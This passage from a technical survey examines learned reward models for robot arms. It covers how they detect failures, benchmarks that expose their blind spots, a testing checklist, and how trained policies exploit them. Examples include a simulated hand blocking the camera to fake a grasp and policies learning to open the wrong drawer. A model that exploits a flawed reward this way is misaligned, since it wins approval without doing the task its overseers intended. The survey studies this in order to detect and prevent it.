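The last column shows that the invented failures made no meaningful difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. The failures in the rest of the test set came from the same two methods that produced the training examples, so part of the overall improvement may come from that similarity. The ablation shows that a model needs varied failures to judge varied robots, but not that edited successes can replace real failures.

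### Training a real arm with RoboReward

A stronger test is whether a robot can learn from the scores. Lee and colleagues tested this on a WidowX arm with a policy that had already been trained on many tasks. The arm had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel in one task and pull a drawer open in the other.

The policy received one reward after each attempt. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, gave scores from 1 to 5 without further training. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts of up to 70 steps each. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

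| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that human rewards did, without anyone scoring the attempts. On the monkey task, it led to 10 successes, against 15 with human rewards, but with 20 trials that difference could be due to chance. Gemini led to only 2 successes on the same task, and that difference is less likely to be chance. RoboReward may have had an advantage because its training set included several thousand examples from the same type of arm, though none showed the tasks or setting used here.

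Lee and colleagues looked for the cause of Gemini's poor rewards by examining three of its mistakes and asking it to describe the videos:

- The gripper missed the drawer handle and ended up to its right, with the drawer still closed. Gemini gave the attempt 5 out of 5, and its description had the fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box.
- In another attempt, the arm did open the drawer. Gemini gave it 2 out of 5, and its description ended with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp" the handle.
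- The arm held the monkey above the towel without clearly putting it down. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 and described the arm placing the toy on the cloth.

The descriptions identified the objects correctly, down to a can of green beans in the background. The errors concerned contact and the last moments of the attempt, which decide whether it succeeded. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills gaps in the visual evidence with what usually happens in such a task. If so, false positives will be most common when the robot makes the right movements but doesn't achieve the intended effect. Three chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but a policy can learn to repeat errors like the first and third. According to the survey, success detection is one of the listed specialities of a later model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which the survey did not test.

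### Learning from comparisons between attempts

RoboReward needs a score for every training video, which is hard to assign when an attempt goes wrong halfway. If the arm grips the box, drops it, grips it again and runs out of time, people could reasonably disagree about its progress at each moment. Judging that a successful attempt was better than this one is much easier. Robometer, which Liang and colleagues released in March 2026, uses such comparisons to learn from failed rollouts that have no progress labels.

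Robometer is also built on Qwen3-VL, in its 4-billion-parameter version. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length gives no hint of quality. It has three outputs:

- *Progress*: how much of the task is complete at each frame of the first video, from 0 to 1.
- *Success*: the probability, at each frame of the first video, that the task is finished.
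- *Preference*: which of the two videos carries out the instruction better.

Robometer needs only one video to score a single attempt, and it uses the first two outputs. Each progress estimate depends only on the current and earlier frames, so the model can provide rewards while the robot is still moving.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

The preference loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the better video. The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 1.61 when p is 0.2.

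Robometer also uses elapsed time to label progress, giving frame t of a successful video with T frames the label t/T. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each, which lets it represent a situation that could be either early or late in the task. A label of 0.375 is converted to a 75% probability for the bin centred on 0.35 and 25% for the bin centred on 0.45. The progress estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

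The success label is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all others, so the loss gives the rarer successes extra weight. Some recordings continue after the task is done, so Liang and colleagues examined ten from each source and set the point at which the task usually ended. If that point varied too much, they used the source only for comparisons.

The pairs of videos come from three places:

1. Two attempts at the same instruction, one of which was more successful.
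2. Two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The video of the other task gets a progress label of 0 throughout, however well the robot performed it.
3. A successful video and a version of it that runs partly or wholly backwards. Progress labels in the reversed part fall as the frames go back.

The training set, called RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. It contains fewer real failures than its size suggests. About 140,000 recordings, or 13% of the total, come from datasets that Liang and colleagues group as mixing good and bad attempts. Nearly three quarters of those are simulated, which leaves about 38,000 real recordings, many of them successes.

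Comparisons helped even without recorded failures. Liang and colleagues measured Kendall's τ, the ranking score also used in the tests of RynnValue, on attempts by robots in unfamiliar scenes. It was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 after they added comparisons that used no failed rollouts, and 0.64 after they added the failed rollouts. Most of the gain therefore came from edited or mismatched successes, but recorded failures still helped. A network without earlier training on images and text scored 0.01, no better than guessing.

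### What policies learned from Robometer

Liang and colleagues tested the reward on a physical Franka arm controlled by π₀, a large pretrained policy that follows written instructions. They used Robometer to give a reward at every step and to determine when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to put the objects back. In the longer task, which had two stages, they also used it to determine when to move on to the second. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

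| Task | Before practice | With RoboReward 4B | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Practice on the one-stage task took 45 minutes or less. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt. In the two-stage task, its errors also made the robot switch stages at the wrong time.

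The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of Robometer's training. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score a finished attempt once, but here it had to reward each step and detect success. The 4-billion-parameter version used here is also less accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one used to train the WidowX arm. Still, Robometer's extra outputs are a practical advantage, since a robot that practises alone needs some way to tell when to stop.

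Robometer also helped policies learn from recorded data. In one experiment, policies for a small arm missing from Robometer's training set learned two tasks from a mixture of expert and clumsy recordings. Their average success rate with Robometer's rewards was 2.4 times the rate with the best alternative reward. In another experiment, Robometer searched unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for segments relevant to an instruction. Policies trained on the segments it selected succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best alternative method's selections. Some other methods also found many relevant segments, but more of their selections showed failed or clumsy attempts.

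Liang and colleagues also used falling or stalled progress scores to detect failures in 100 recordings of a Franka arm, 70 of which were failures. They measured F1, which is high only when a method misses few failures and raises few false alarms. Robometer averaged 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. RoboReward detected failures better when the robot stirred a pot, and the two tied on putting a spoon in place. Robometer's advantage was largest on folding a towel and pulling out a tissue, where failures can be subtle.

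Robometer is still not safe to optimise without further checks. Luo and colleagues recorded wrong-drawer failures after training on it, and these failures also became more common with RoboReward 8B.

### Failures that edited successes leave out

Reversing a video, cutting it short and pairing it with a different instruction all start with a video in which the robot succeeded. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey that this limits what a model can learn from each edit.

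A dropped object is the clearest example of how a reversed video differs from a real failure. When a video of an arm lifting a box runs backwards, the box goes down in the gripper and the fingers open once it is on the table. A real drop also undoes the lift, but the fingers open in mid-air and the box falls and tumbles, which may last only a frame or two. Shortened videos don't show the drop either, because they end before anything has gone wrong.

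A wrong destination causes a different problem. If the arm puts the box in the left tray when the instruction names the right one, the grip, transport and release are all correct, and only the relation between the box and the tray is wrong. Pairs of unrelated tasks, such as pushing a box and folding a towel, rarely test whether a model detects this error, because the videos differ in almost every other way.

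Re-instructing a video can produce an example of a wrong destination if the new instruction names another place in the same scene. Lee and colleagues, for example, pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. But they describe this pair as partial progress, and their scale gives an attempt with the right object in the wrong place 3 out of 5, more than an attempt that moved nothing. A policy that rarely reaches the right tray could therefore get more reward by filling the wrong one than by failing in the usual ways.

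In the survey's own tests with real policies on real robots, Robometer detected more than half of the cases in which the robot achieved part of the task and later lost that progress. It was also among the specialised models that responded most clearly to wrong placements, but none of those models detected more than half of these errors.

The contrast was sharper in the seven general-purpose models the survey tested, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Compared with their overall rate, these models reported a loss of progress far more often after a drop or a failed release, but barely more often after a placement at the wrong destination. A drop looks like a setback in any task, but a model has to check the destination against the instruction to tell a wrong placement from a successful one.

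Some failures, such as a weak grip, are hard to see, and Robometer does not measure contact force. Its eight frames can also leave out a brief but important event in a long task.

### Newer models

Simulation can produce examples of failure without reversing video. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations. The physics engine computed the effects on the objects, and distances in the simulator provided the progress labels. The team still had to reverse short segments of real videos.

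SOLE-R1 also writes out its reasoning. At each step it receives the instruction, the first frame, several recent frames and its previous estimate. It describes what has changed and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. It was trained on 1.2 million such explanations, drawn from 41,000 videos.

The policies in this study started from random actions, with no demonstrations, success labels or pretrained skills. Across 40 tasks, most of them simulated, policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND produced almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks. Robometer did much better on the Franka arm, where it only had to improve a policy that already succeeded in a fifth of its attempts. An arm moving at random spends most of its time in situations that no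 demonstration contains, and its reward has to distinguish slightly better failures from slightly worse ones.

Schroeder and colleagues also trained a version of SOLE-R1 on expert videos alone, with simple reversals of those videos as the only examples of failure. Policies exploited this version much more often because it gave high scores to states that merely looked close to the goal. This supports the survey's argument that reversed successes are a poor substitute for real failed attempts. The full model still made mistakes when an important event was brief, when the camera didn't show an object's state clearly, or when an object was near its goal but hadn't reached it.

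Yuheng, from November 2026, changes both the labels and the way the user states the goal. The user supplies an instruction and a few frames from one successful demonstration, each marked with a percentage. For the red box, these might be 0% at the start, 25% when the gripper touches the box, 70% when the box is halfway and 100% when it is on the mark. The model compares a new image with each frame and outputs

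progress = Σ π_i · p_i

where p_i is the percentage marked on frame i and π_i is the weight that the model gives to that frame. If an image gets a weight of 0.3 for the 25% frame and 0.7 for the 70% frame, its progress is 56.5%. The user can change the scale without retraining. In a drawer-closing task, changing the label of the middle frame from 20% to 60% moved the model's score for that moment from 20.3% to 59.9%.

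Liu and colleagues trained Yuheng on 16,321 rollouts, a small fraction of Robometer's training set. A large vision-language model described the stages of each task, then scored every stored frame by what the robot had achieved so far, so the score can stay level during a pause and fall after the robot drops something. Training the larger version of Yuheng on elapsed time instead of these scores raised its average error from 9.8 to 24.6 percentage points. However, the model trained on elapsed time could learn only from successful rollouts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better labels from that of training on failures.

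In one test video, a robot lifted a fork and dropped it outside the box it was meant for. Yuheng's score fell from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's kept rising to 71%. Liang and colleagues had shown that Robometer correctly lowered its score when a robot dropped a marker, so it detects some drops but not all. Over 1,101 rollouts, Yuheng's final score was in the correct third of the scale 78.7% of the time, compared with 54.6% for Robometer. GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model that received the same marked frames as Yuheng, was in the correct third 80.9% of the time. Robometer can't use such frames, so part of its disadvantage comes from having less information about the goal.

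These results are evidence of progress on dropped objects. They are weaker evidence about wrong destinations, because the main comparison combines all unsuccessful attempts. Liu and colleagues propose using Yuheng as a reward for training policies, but their evidence comes from scoring recorded rollouts, where no policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

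## Testing a learned reward before training on it

Scoring recorded rollouts takes far less robot time than training a policy, so it makes sense to test a comparator on recordings first. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect rollouts and establish the true success of each one from simulator state, extra sensors or a person.
2. Run the comparator on them exactly as it will run in training, with the same cameras, frame rate and wording of the goal.
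3. Compare its scores with the truth, counting each kind of mistake separately.

A bad result in a test before training can rule out a comparator. But the test can't show which of the comparator's mistakes training will amplify, because the policy can't react to the scores. Finding those mistakes takes a separate check. The result also depends on the tester's choice of rollouts and measure, and the two most common measures can both miss serious mistakes.

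### Error on held-out labels

For graded scores, a common measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and true scores on held-out rollouts. Lee and colleagues tested whether this error predicts how well a policy will learn. They saved versions of a reward model before and at several stages of its training on three simulated tasks, then used each one as the reward for a full reinforcement-learning run. Versions with lower error produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The pattern also held on their physical arm, where RoboReward 8B, with a benchmark error of 0.665 levels, trained better policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, at 0.906.

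The physical comparison involved only two models. In simulation, the versions differed mainly in how long they had trained. The weaker ones were probably worse in most respects, and many other measures would have ranked them similarly. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for choosing between two models that are built differently but have similar errors.

Two reward models with the same average error can also have very different effects on a policy. Suppose 100 failed rollouts all deserve a score of 1. One model gives 80 of them a 2, and another gives 20 of them a 5. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.8, but the second gives full reward to a fifth of the failures.

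A reward model's average error over many robots can also hide a large error on the robot it will be used to train. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one collection of recordings and 1.491 on another. RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error of the 22 models, but its error on one two-armed robot was 1.394.

The gap can be larger on recordings from other projects. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. Models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and their accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. RoboReward 8B came seventh with 0.62, and it judged all 30 attempts from a source that contained only failures to be successful. Guardian, a model built to detect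 robot failures, scored 0.85 on edited failures that its developers had released, but 0.50 on real policy failures from another source.

### Agreement with the order of the frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), the paper behind GVL, introduced another common measure, *value-order correlation* (VOC), which compares how a video's frames rank by score and by time. VOC is 1 if the score rises with every frame and −1 if it always falls. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes VOC only on successful demonstrations without mistakes, where later frames should be closer to the goal. It uses separate tests to check whether the score drops and rebounds around a retry.

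VOC is easy to compute because it needs no labels beyond the frame numbers. But a program that outputs the time of each frame without using the video gets a perfect VOC of 1. A comparator with a high VOC may be tracking the task, or it may have learned only that robots usually succeed by the end of a video.

On a rollout with a setback, an accurate score even does worse than the clock. Suppose a robot drops the box after the fourth of ten frames and then starts again. The true progress might be 10, 30, 50, 70, 5, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. If d is the difference between a frame's rank by progress and its rank by time, the correlation is

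1 − 6 · Σd² / ( N(N² − 1) ) = 1 − 6 · 60 / 990 = 0.64

The accurate score gets 0.64 and the clock gets 1. Small setbacks barely affect the result, however. In *UR-VC* (2026), a method for correcting time-based progress labels produced scores that had a 0.98 correlation with elapsed time, even though they fell noticeably over the 1.7 seconds after 13.4% of frames.

Changing the instruction can reveal whether a learned reward only tracks elapsed time. The GVL paper paired the videos of 13 tasks with every task's instruction. Value-order correlation (VOC) was highest for the matching instruction on 9 of the 13 tasks, whereas a reward that only tracked time would have scored the same with every instruction. Results were much worse when the model received the frames in order instead of shuffled.

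Another test, from *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the test result is the average of its correlations with the correct order in each half. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 and −1, for an average of 0. TOPReward, which scores how likely a vision-language model is to confirm that the task is complete, had a VOC of 0.94 in its larger version but only 0.25 on this test. That implies a correlation of about −0.43 in the backward half, so its score mostly kept rising while the video showed the task being undone. GPT-6.1 Sol had a VOC of 0.99 and got 0.96 on this test.

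A video played backward is only a rough substitute for a real setback. Robometer scored 0.89 on the forward-and-backward test, but it had been trained on reversed videos, so the test closely resembled its training. It did much worse on real failures.

### Four contrasts from real failures

Liang and colleagues built such a test, RRM-Bench-1K, for their survey of robotic reward models. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. All the failures happened naturally. The benchmark compares situations that look alike but deserve different judgments:

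| Contrast | Example | What makes it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The arm makes a watering motion, but the plant gets no water | The movement resembles a successful attempt |
| Wrong object or destination | The arm puts a product into the wrong basket | The grip, transport and release all look correct |
| Achievement later lost | The arm shelves a book, then sweeps the book and the shelf off the table | Part of the task really was complete |
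| Hidden decisive view | The wrist camera doesn't show where the object ended up | The image contains no evidence of success or failure |

Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task. A program turned these marks into a score that rises when work is completed and falls when work is lost. From one second to the next, the score rose 15,679 times and fell 1,702 times.

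Liang and colleagues tested 27 *evaluators*, most of them specialised reward models. They queried the general-purpose models in two ways. In *pair* queries, the model received two neighbouring images and judged whether the task had moved forwards or backwards. In *sequence* queries, it received the whole video in order and gave a completion percentage for each image.

### How rarely models notice lost progress

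The table shows how some of the evaluators handled the falls when they had one camera view.

| Evaluator | Falls noticed | Reported falls that were real | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair queries | 36% | 33% | 0.632 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence queries | 24% | 74% | 0.553 |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% | 0.596 |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% | 0.554 |
| RynnValue 4B | 51% | 15% | 0.509 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4% | 21% | 0.241 |
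| Always answers "rising" | 0% | none reported | 0.474 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance between detecting falls and avoiding false alarms, but it missed about two thirds of the falls with pair queries and three quarters with sequence queries. RynnValue detected half, but only about one in seven of the falls it reported was real. A policy trained with its score as the reward would often lose reward for correct actions.

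The last column, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. For each direction, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the evaluator's reports that were correct and R is the share of real changes it detected. A program that always outputs "rising", without using any images, has P = 0.902 and R = 1 for rises, which gives an F1 of 0.948. Its F1 for falls is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.474, higher than that of 9 of the 18 specialised evaluators tested with one view. On VOC, a clock scored 1.000, higher than any evaluator. RoboReward had one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models (0.807) but detected the fewest falls.

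Some of the missed falls may not be serious mistakes. About half of them mark the end of a failed attempt, where the labels give temporary credit and then withdraw it. A comparator that gave no credit for the attempt would have nothing to withdraw, but the benchmark would still count a missed fall. A miss is more clearly a mistake in the rarer falls where the robot lost something it had already achieved. VLAC-Cut detected only 15% of these, although it had the highest F1 for falls among the specialised single-view evaluators. These falls came from just seven attempts, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

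RoboValue also tests how a model's scores change after the robot makes a mistake. The robot either carries on without correcting it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. To pass, a score has to move in the right direction at each marked stage, so it must fall again when a correction doesn't work. The best model passed 39% of these tests, compared with about 17% for guessing every direction at random. Several models, including TOPReward, raised their scores during an attempted correction more often than they lowered them after it failed. A policy could exploit this by attempting corrections that achieve nothing.

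Labelled recordings of real setbacks are scarce. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with labels for the frames that contain mistakes, which make up only 1.3% of all frames. Every recording ends in success, so the dataset can test how a comparator responds to a mistake and a recovery, but not whether it accepts a failed result.

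### Same video, different instruction

A tester can use successful recordings to check whether a learned reward detects the wrong object by changing the instruction. Liu and colleagues keep the video fixed and change the object, action, destination or another requirement in the instruction. The comparator's progress estimate should be higher for the original instruction than for the altered one.

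Robometer scored the correct instruction above the altered one in 85% of cases when the action had changed, but in only 54% when the object had changed, barely better than chance. RynnValue 4B reached 79% for changed objects. Flora, a reward model trained on partly completed tasks and step-by-step criteria, did best on this test, with 81%. The Robo-Dopamine models usually gave both instructions exactly the same score. They also receive images from a demonstration, and Liu and colleagues suggest that they rely on those images much more than on the text.

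Robometer's result on the instruction test is a warning sign for training, since Luo and colleagues found that policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often. This weakness can be found without training a policy, but the test can't establish that it caused the drawer failures, because the two experiments used different tasks.

### Sorting whole rollouts

A comparator that misses most setbacks can still be good at choosing between finished rollouts. Liang and colleagues took 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others, and checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete. This was true in 85% of tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol, 75% for Flora and 38% for TOPReward, compared with 44% for a random choice.

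Another test was to rank all the attempts by final score and keep the top tenth. Every attempt kept using Robometer's scores was fully complete, compared with 93% for RoboReward and 47% for random selection. RoboReward reached 93% even though its output stayed the same through 73% of the changes in task progress.

These results are compatible because a filter that keeps only the top tenth can still work if it rejects many real successes, while a reward given at every step has to reflect small changes as they happen. This may partly explain why RoboReward did much worse than Robometer on the Franka arm.

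A model that detects falls well can still give failed attempts high final scores. Liang and colleagues examined 34 failures involving motion without effect, a wrong object or another broken requirement. They counted how many received a final score at least as high as the median for complete attempts at the same task. VLAC-Cut had the highest F1 for falls among the specialised models with one view, but half of the failures scored that high under it. The figure was 3% for Flora, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer.

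### Agreement with human judgment

Success labels leave out much of what people care about, such as whether the robot spilled something on the way. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) used RoboArena's recordings and human scores (0 to 100) to test ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL running on GPT-5. For each pair of attempts at the same task, it checked whether the reward model preferred the same attempt as the human scorer.

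The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for pick-and-place tasks. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and turning objects, and to 52–62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one recording, a robot poured nuts partly outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In another, a robot knocked a lid against a bowl that the instruction had told it to avoid, but all three models gave it high rewards.

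Some of the disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues summed each model's rewards over the whole attempt. If those rewards are progress scores, a failed attempt that stays just short of the goal for a long time can get a higher total than a successful one, even if every score is accurate. The total is still relevant to training, since a policy that receives these scores as its reward is trained to maximise their sum.

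Tian and colleagues blame the errors on a shortage of failure data. Laboratories avoid dangerous failures, and when failures do occur, they often leave them out of published datasets. To test this explanation, the researchers added examples of failure to GVL's prompt without retraining the model:

- *Written descriptions* of common failures at the task made little or no difference.
- *Descriptions with images from real failures* improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, but did not help with tool use.
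- *Descriptions, images and a score for each moment* of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

GVL generated ten sets of moment-by-moment scores for each pair of attempts, and the researchers kept a set that matched the human evaluator's ranking of the pair.

The experiment supports showing a comparator real failures instead of only describing them. It is weaker evidence that a lack of failure data caused the original errors. No prompt showed successful recordings in place of the failures, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing any examples of the task. The failures also came from the tasks being tested, and a user with a new task may not have such recordings yet.

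An alternative explanation is that the cameras don't show enough. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts without measurements of force or touch. But RoboArena's evaluators ran the trials themselves, so they may have seen details the recordings missed. Another proposal, instead of collecting failures, is to have the model estimate its own uncertainty, but Tian and colleagues answer that calibrating a false-positive rate is extremely difficult with only successes.

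### When the camera can't show the result

Missing evidence also causes errors. Liang and colleagues checked whether each video's camera view was good enough to judge the task and found that 36% were not. When they compared good and poor views of the same attempt, 24 of 26 evaluators had a lower macro-F1 with the poor view. For RynnValue 8B, it fell from 0.570 to 0.441.

Another 22 videos showed nothing relevant to the task. In pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress at 55–99% of the moments when the hidden task changed. Their instructions allowed only "forwards" or "backwards" as answers. In sequence queries, the same models kept their scores almost constant, which is sensible when nothing relevant is visible, but the benchmark counts it as an error. None of the evaluators could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a robot that uses one needs a separate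 check that the decisive part of the scene is visible.

More cameras can help. In pair queries on 205 clips filmed by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.348 with the main view to 0.514 with all three. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved. But these multi-camera models gave different answers when the testers changed which camera came first, so the camera order should be the same in testing and training.

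Even a clear outside view may not show whether two parts are in contact. On a set of assembly tasks, no model that Navasardyan and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to predict success, and longer reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong.

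Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, compared what cameras and joint sensors reveal about *false successes*, failed attempts that the robot's own detector accepted. A scripted controller operated two simulated arms, with the objects' positions and friction varied randomly. Bedi kept 500 accepted attempts for each of two tasks. According to the simulator, 48% of the accepted attempts to hand a cube from one arm to the other had failed, as had 32% of those to insert a peg using both arms.

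One classifier then checked for these failures using only the arms' joint speeds, and another used only the object's position and size in the final camera image.

| Task | False successes found from joint speeds | False successes found from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

A failed handover changes the weight an arm carries, which affects how its joints move. A peg that looks inserted but isn't affects joint motion less. The joint-speed classifier also wrongly rejected 19% of successful insertions, compared with 1% for the image classifier.

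The joint-speed results are probably too optimistic for a real robot. They relied partly on differences of about one part in a thousand, in a simulator that added no sensor noise. The scripted controller also used the peg's position to adjust its movements, which gave the classifier an extra clue. The image classifier's task was easy as well, because it could find the object by colour in a clean simulated picture. The models tested on real assembly videos had no such shortcut, so their poor results don't contradict the image classifier's success. The study covered only two tasks with one random seed.

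False successes can also make the test results wrong. If the robot's own detector supplies the labels, the test counts it as an error when a comparator correctly rejects a false success.

### A checklist

1. **Use failures from the policy that will be trained.** Record its attempts from the intended starting positions and have a person or independent sensors label them. Report false positives and false negatives separately. If a comparator rejects all of 30 independent failures, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures without an error.
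2. **Add hard negatives.** Include the wrong object, the wrong destination, a near miss and the right movement without its effect. Score successful videos with altered instructions as well, changing one detail at a time. Count the results for each type of failure, because an average can hide a weakness that the policy will exploit.
3. **Test reversals.** Include real drops, lost achievements and failed corrections. Check that the score falls when progress is lost, and count how often it falls when the robot is doing well. Backward playback is a useful first check, but it can't replace real setbacks, especially if the comparator trained on reversed videos.
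4. **Reduce the views.** Score the same attempts with the decisive camera covered or missing. If the comparator still reports success, add a check for visibility, another camera or a contact sensor before using it as a reward.
5. **Run a clock-only baseline.** Score every rollout by elapsed time alone, and add a program that always predicts progress. A comparator that can't beat both on rollouts with setbacks shouldn't supply a reward at every step. It may still be useful for ranking finished rollouts if its final scores pass a separate test.

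## Detecting and repairing exploitation during training

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between short video clips. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video, so people approved of it. The researchers had to add visual cues to the scene to help people judge depth. Schroeder and colleagues found that general-purpose vision-language models still make similar mistakes, sometimes judging that a hidden object has been lifted.

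Training can turn a rare error like this into the robot's usual behaviour. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues measured this by training policies against fixed reward models, then using the simulator's record of joints and contacts to see what each policy had learned to do.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, the instruction is "open the middle drawer", and the upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The initial policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. In the rest, it usually made little progress.

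Each training run then consisted of 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. One group of runs used Robometer's success probability at the end of the rollout as the reward, and another used RoboReward-8B's score, rescaled from 0 to 1. The control group used the middle drawer's true opening distance as a fraction of 54 mm. The table shows the change in each outcome, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
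|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe for practice | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that all four rewards worked. In the control, wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, so the task and the training algorithm didn't cause these failures. After more runs, eight for each reward, Robometer still produced 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than the true-completion reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12 points.

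The third row uses the reward that the Robometer paper recommends for unsupervised practice, which combines Robometer's progress score with a per-step penalty and a success threshold. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, Robometer's success probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It also tended to pass the threshold earlier in the failures, which reduced their total penalty.

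A second study used a different drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Luo and colleagues compared outcomes from each test starting point before and after training with Robometer. Across five runs, 302 failures that didn't involve the wrong drawer became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training had mostly replaced weak attempts with competent ones, though some of these were on the wrong drawer.

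The team then ran the policies from the main study, without further training, on a Franka arm with a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each group had 120 trials. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. The gap between the two trained groups is 14 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, but 120 trials per group are too few to be sure of those gains.

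### How an accuracy of 85% hid the problem

Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.850. This probability is the *AUROC*, and guessing would give 0.5. For wrong-drawer failures, it was only 0.539.

The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each type of failure is. The initial policy's 424 failures comprised 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others. Robometer scored successes above the others with probability 0.914, so

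0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76. Most failures in the test were easy ones, which training would soon make rarer.

To find out why Robometer confused the drawers, Luo and colleagues used it to score the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every type of rollout scored close to zero, so the scores did depend on the kind of task in the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", Robometer gave a lower average score to rollouts that opened the top drawer (0.60) than to those that opened the middle one (0.75). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Neither model reliably matched the words "middle" and "top" to the right drawer.

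### What training does to each outcome

A formula explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(τ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here τ is a rollout, r(τ) is its learned reward and π₀ is the initial policy. The second term penalizes departure from π₀, where KL is the average of log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) over rollouts from the new policy π. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so 1/β measures how strongly training optimizes the learned reward.

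The solution treats the probability π(τ) of each rollout as a separate quantity, with the condition that they sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(τ) to zero gives

r(τ) − β · log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) − constant = 0

and therefore

π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is called an *exponential tilt*. Training multiplies the probability of each rollout by a factor that depends only on its reward, whether or not the rollout achieved the goal.

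Applying this formula to the drawer results requires assuming that every rollout of one type gets the same score. Scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.32 over all rollouts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. With 1/β = 1, the shares change as follows.

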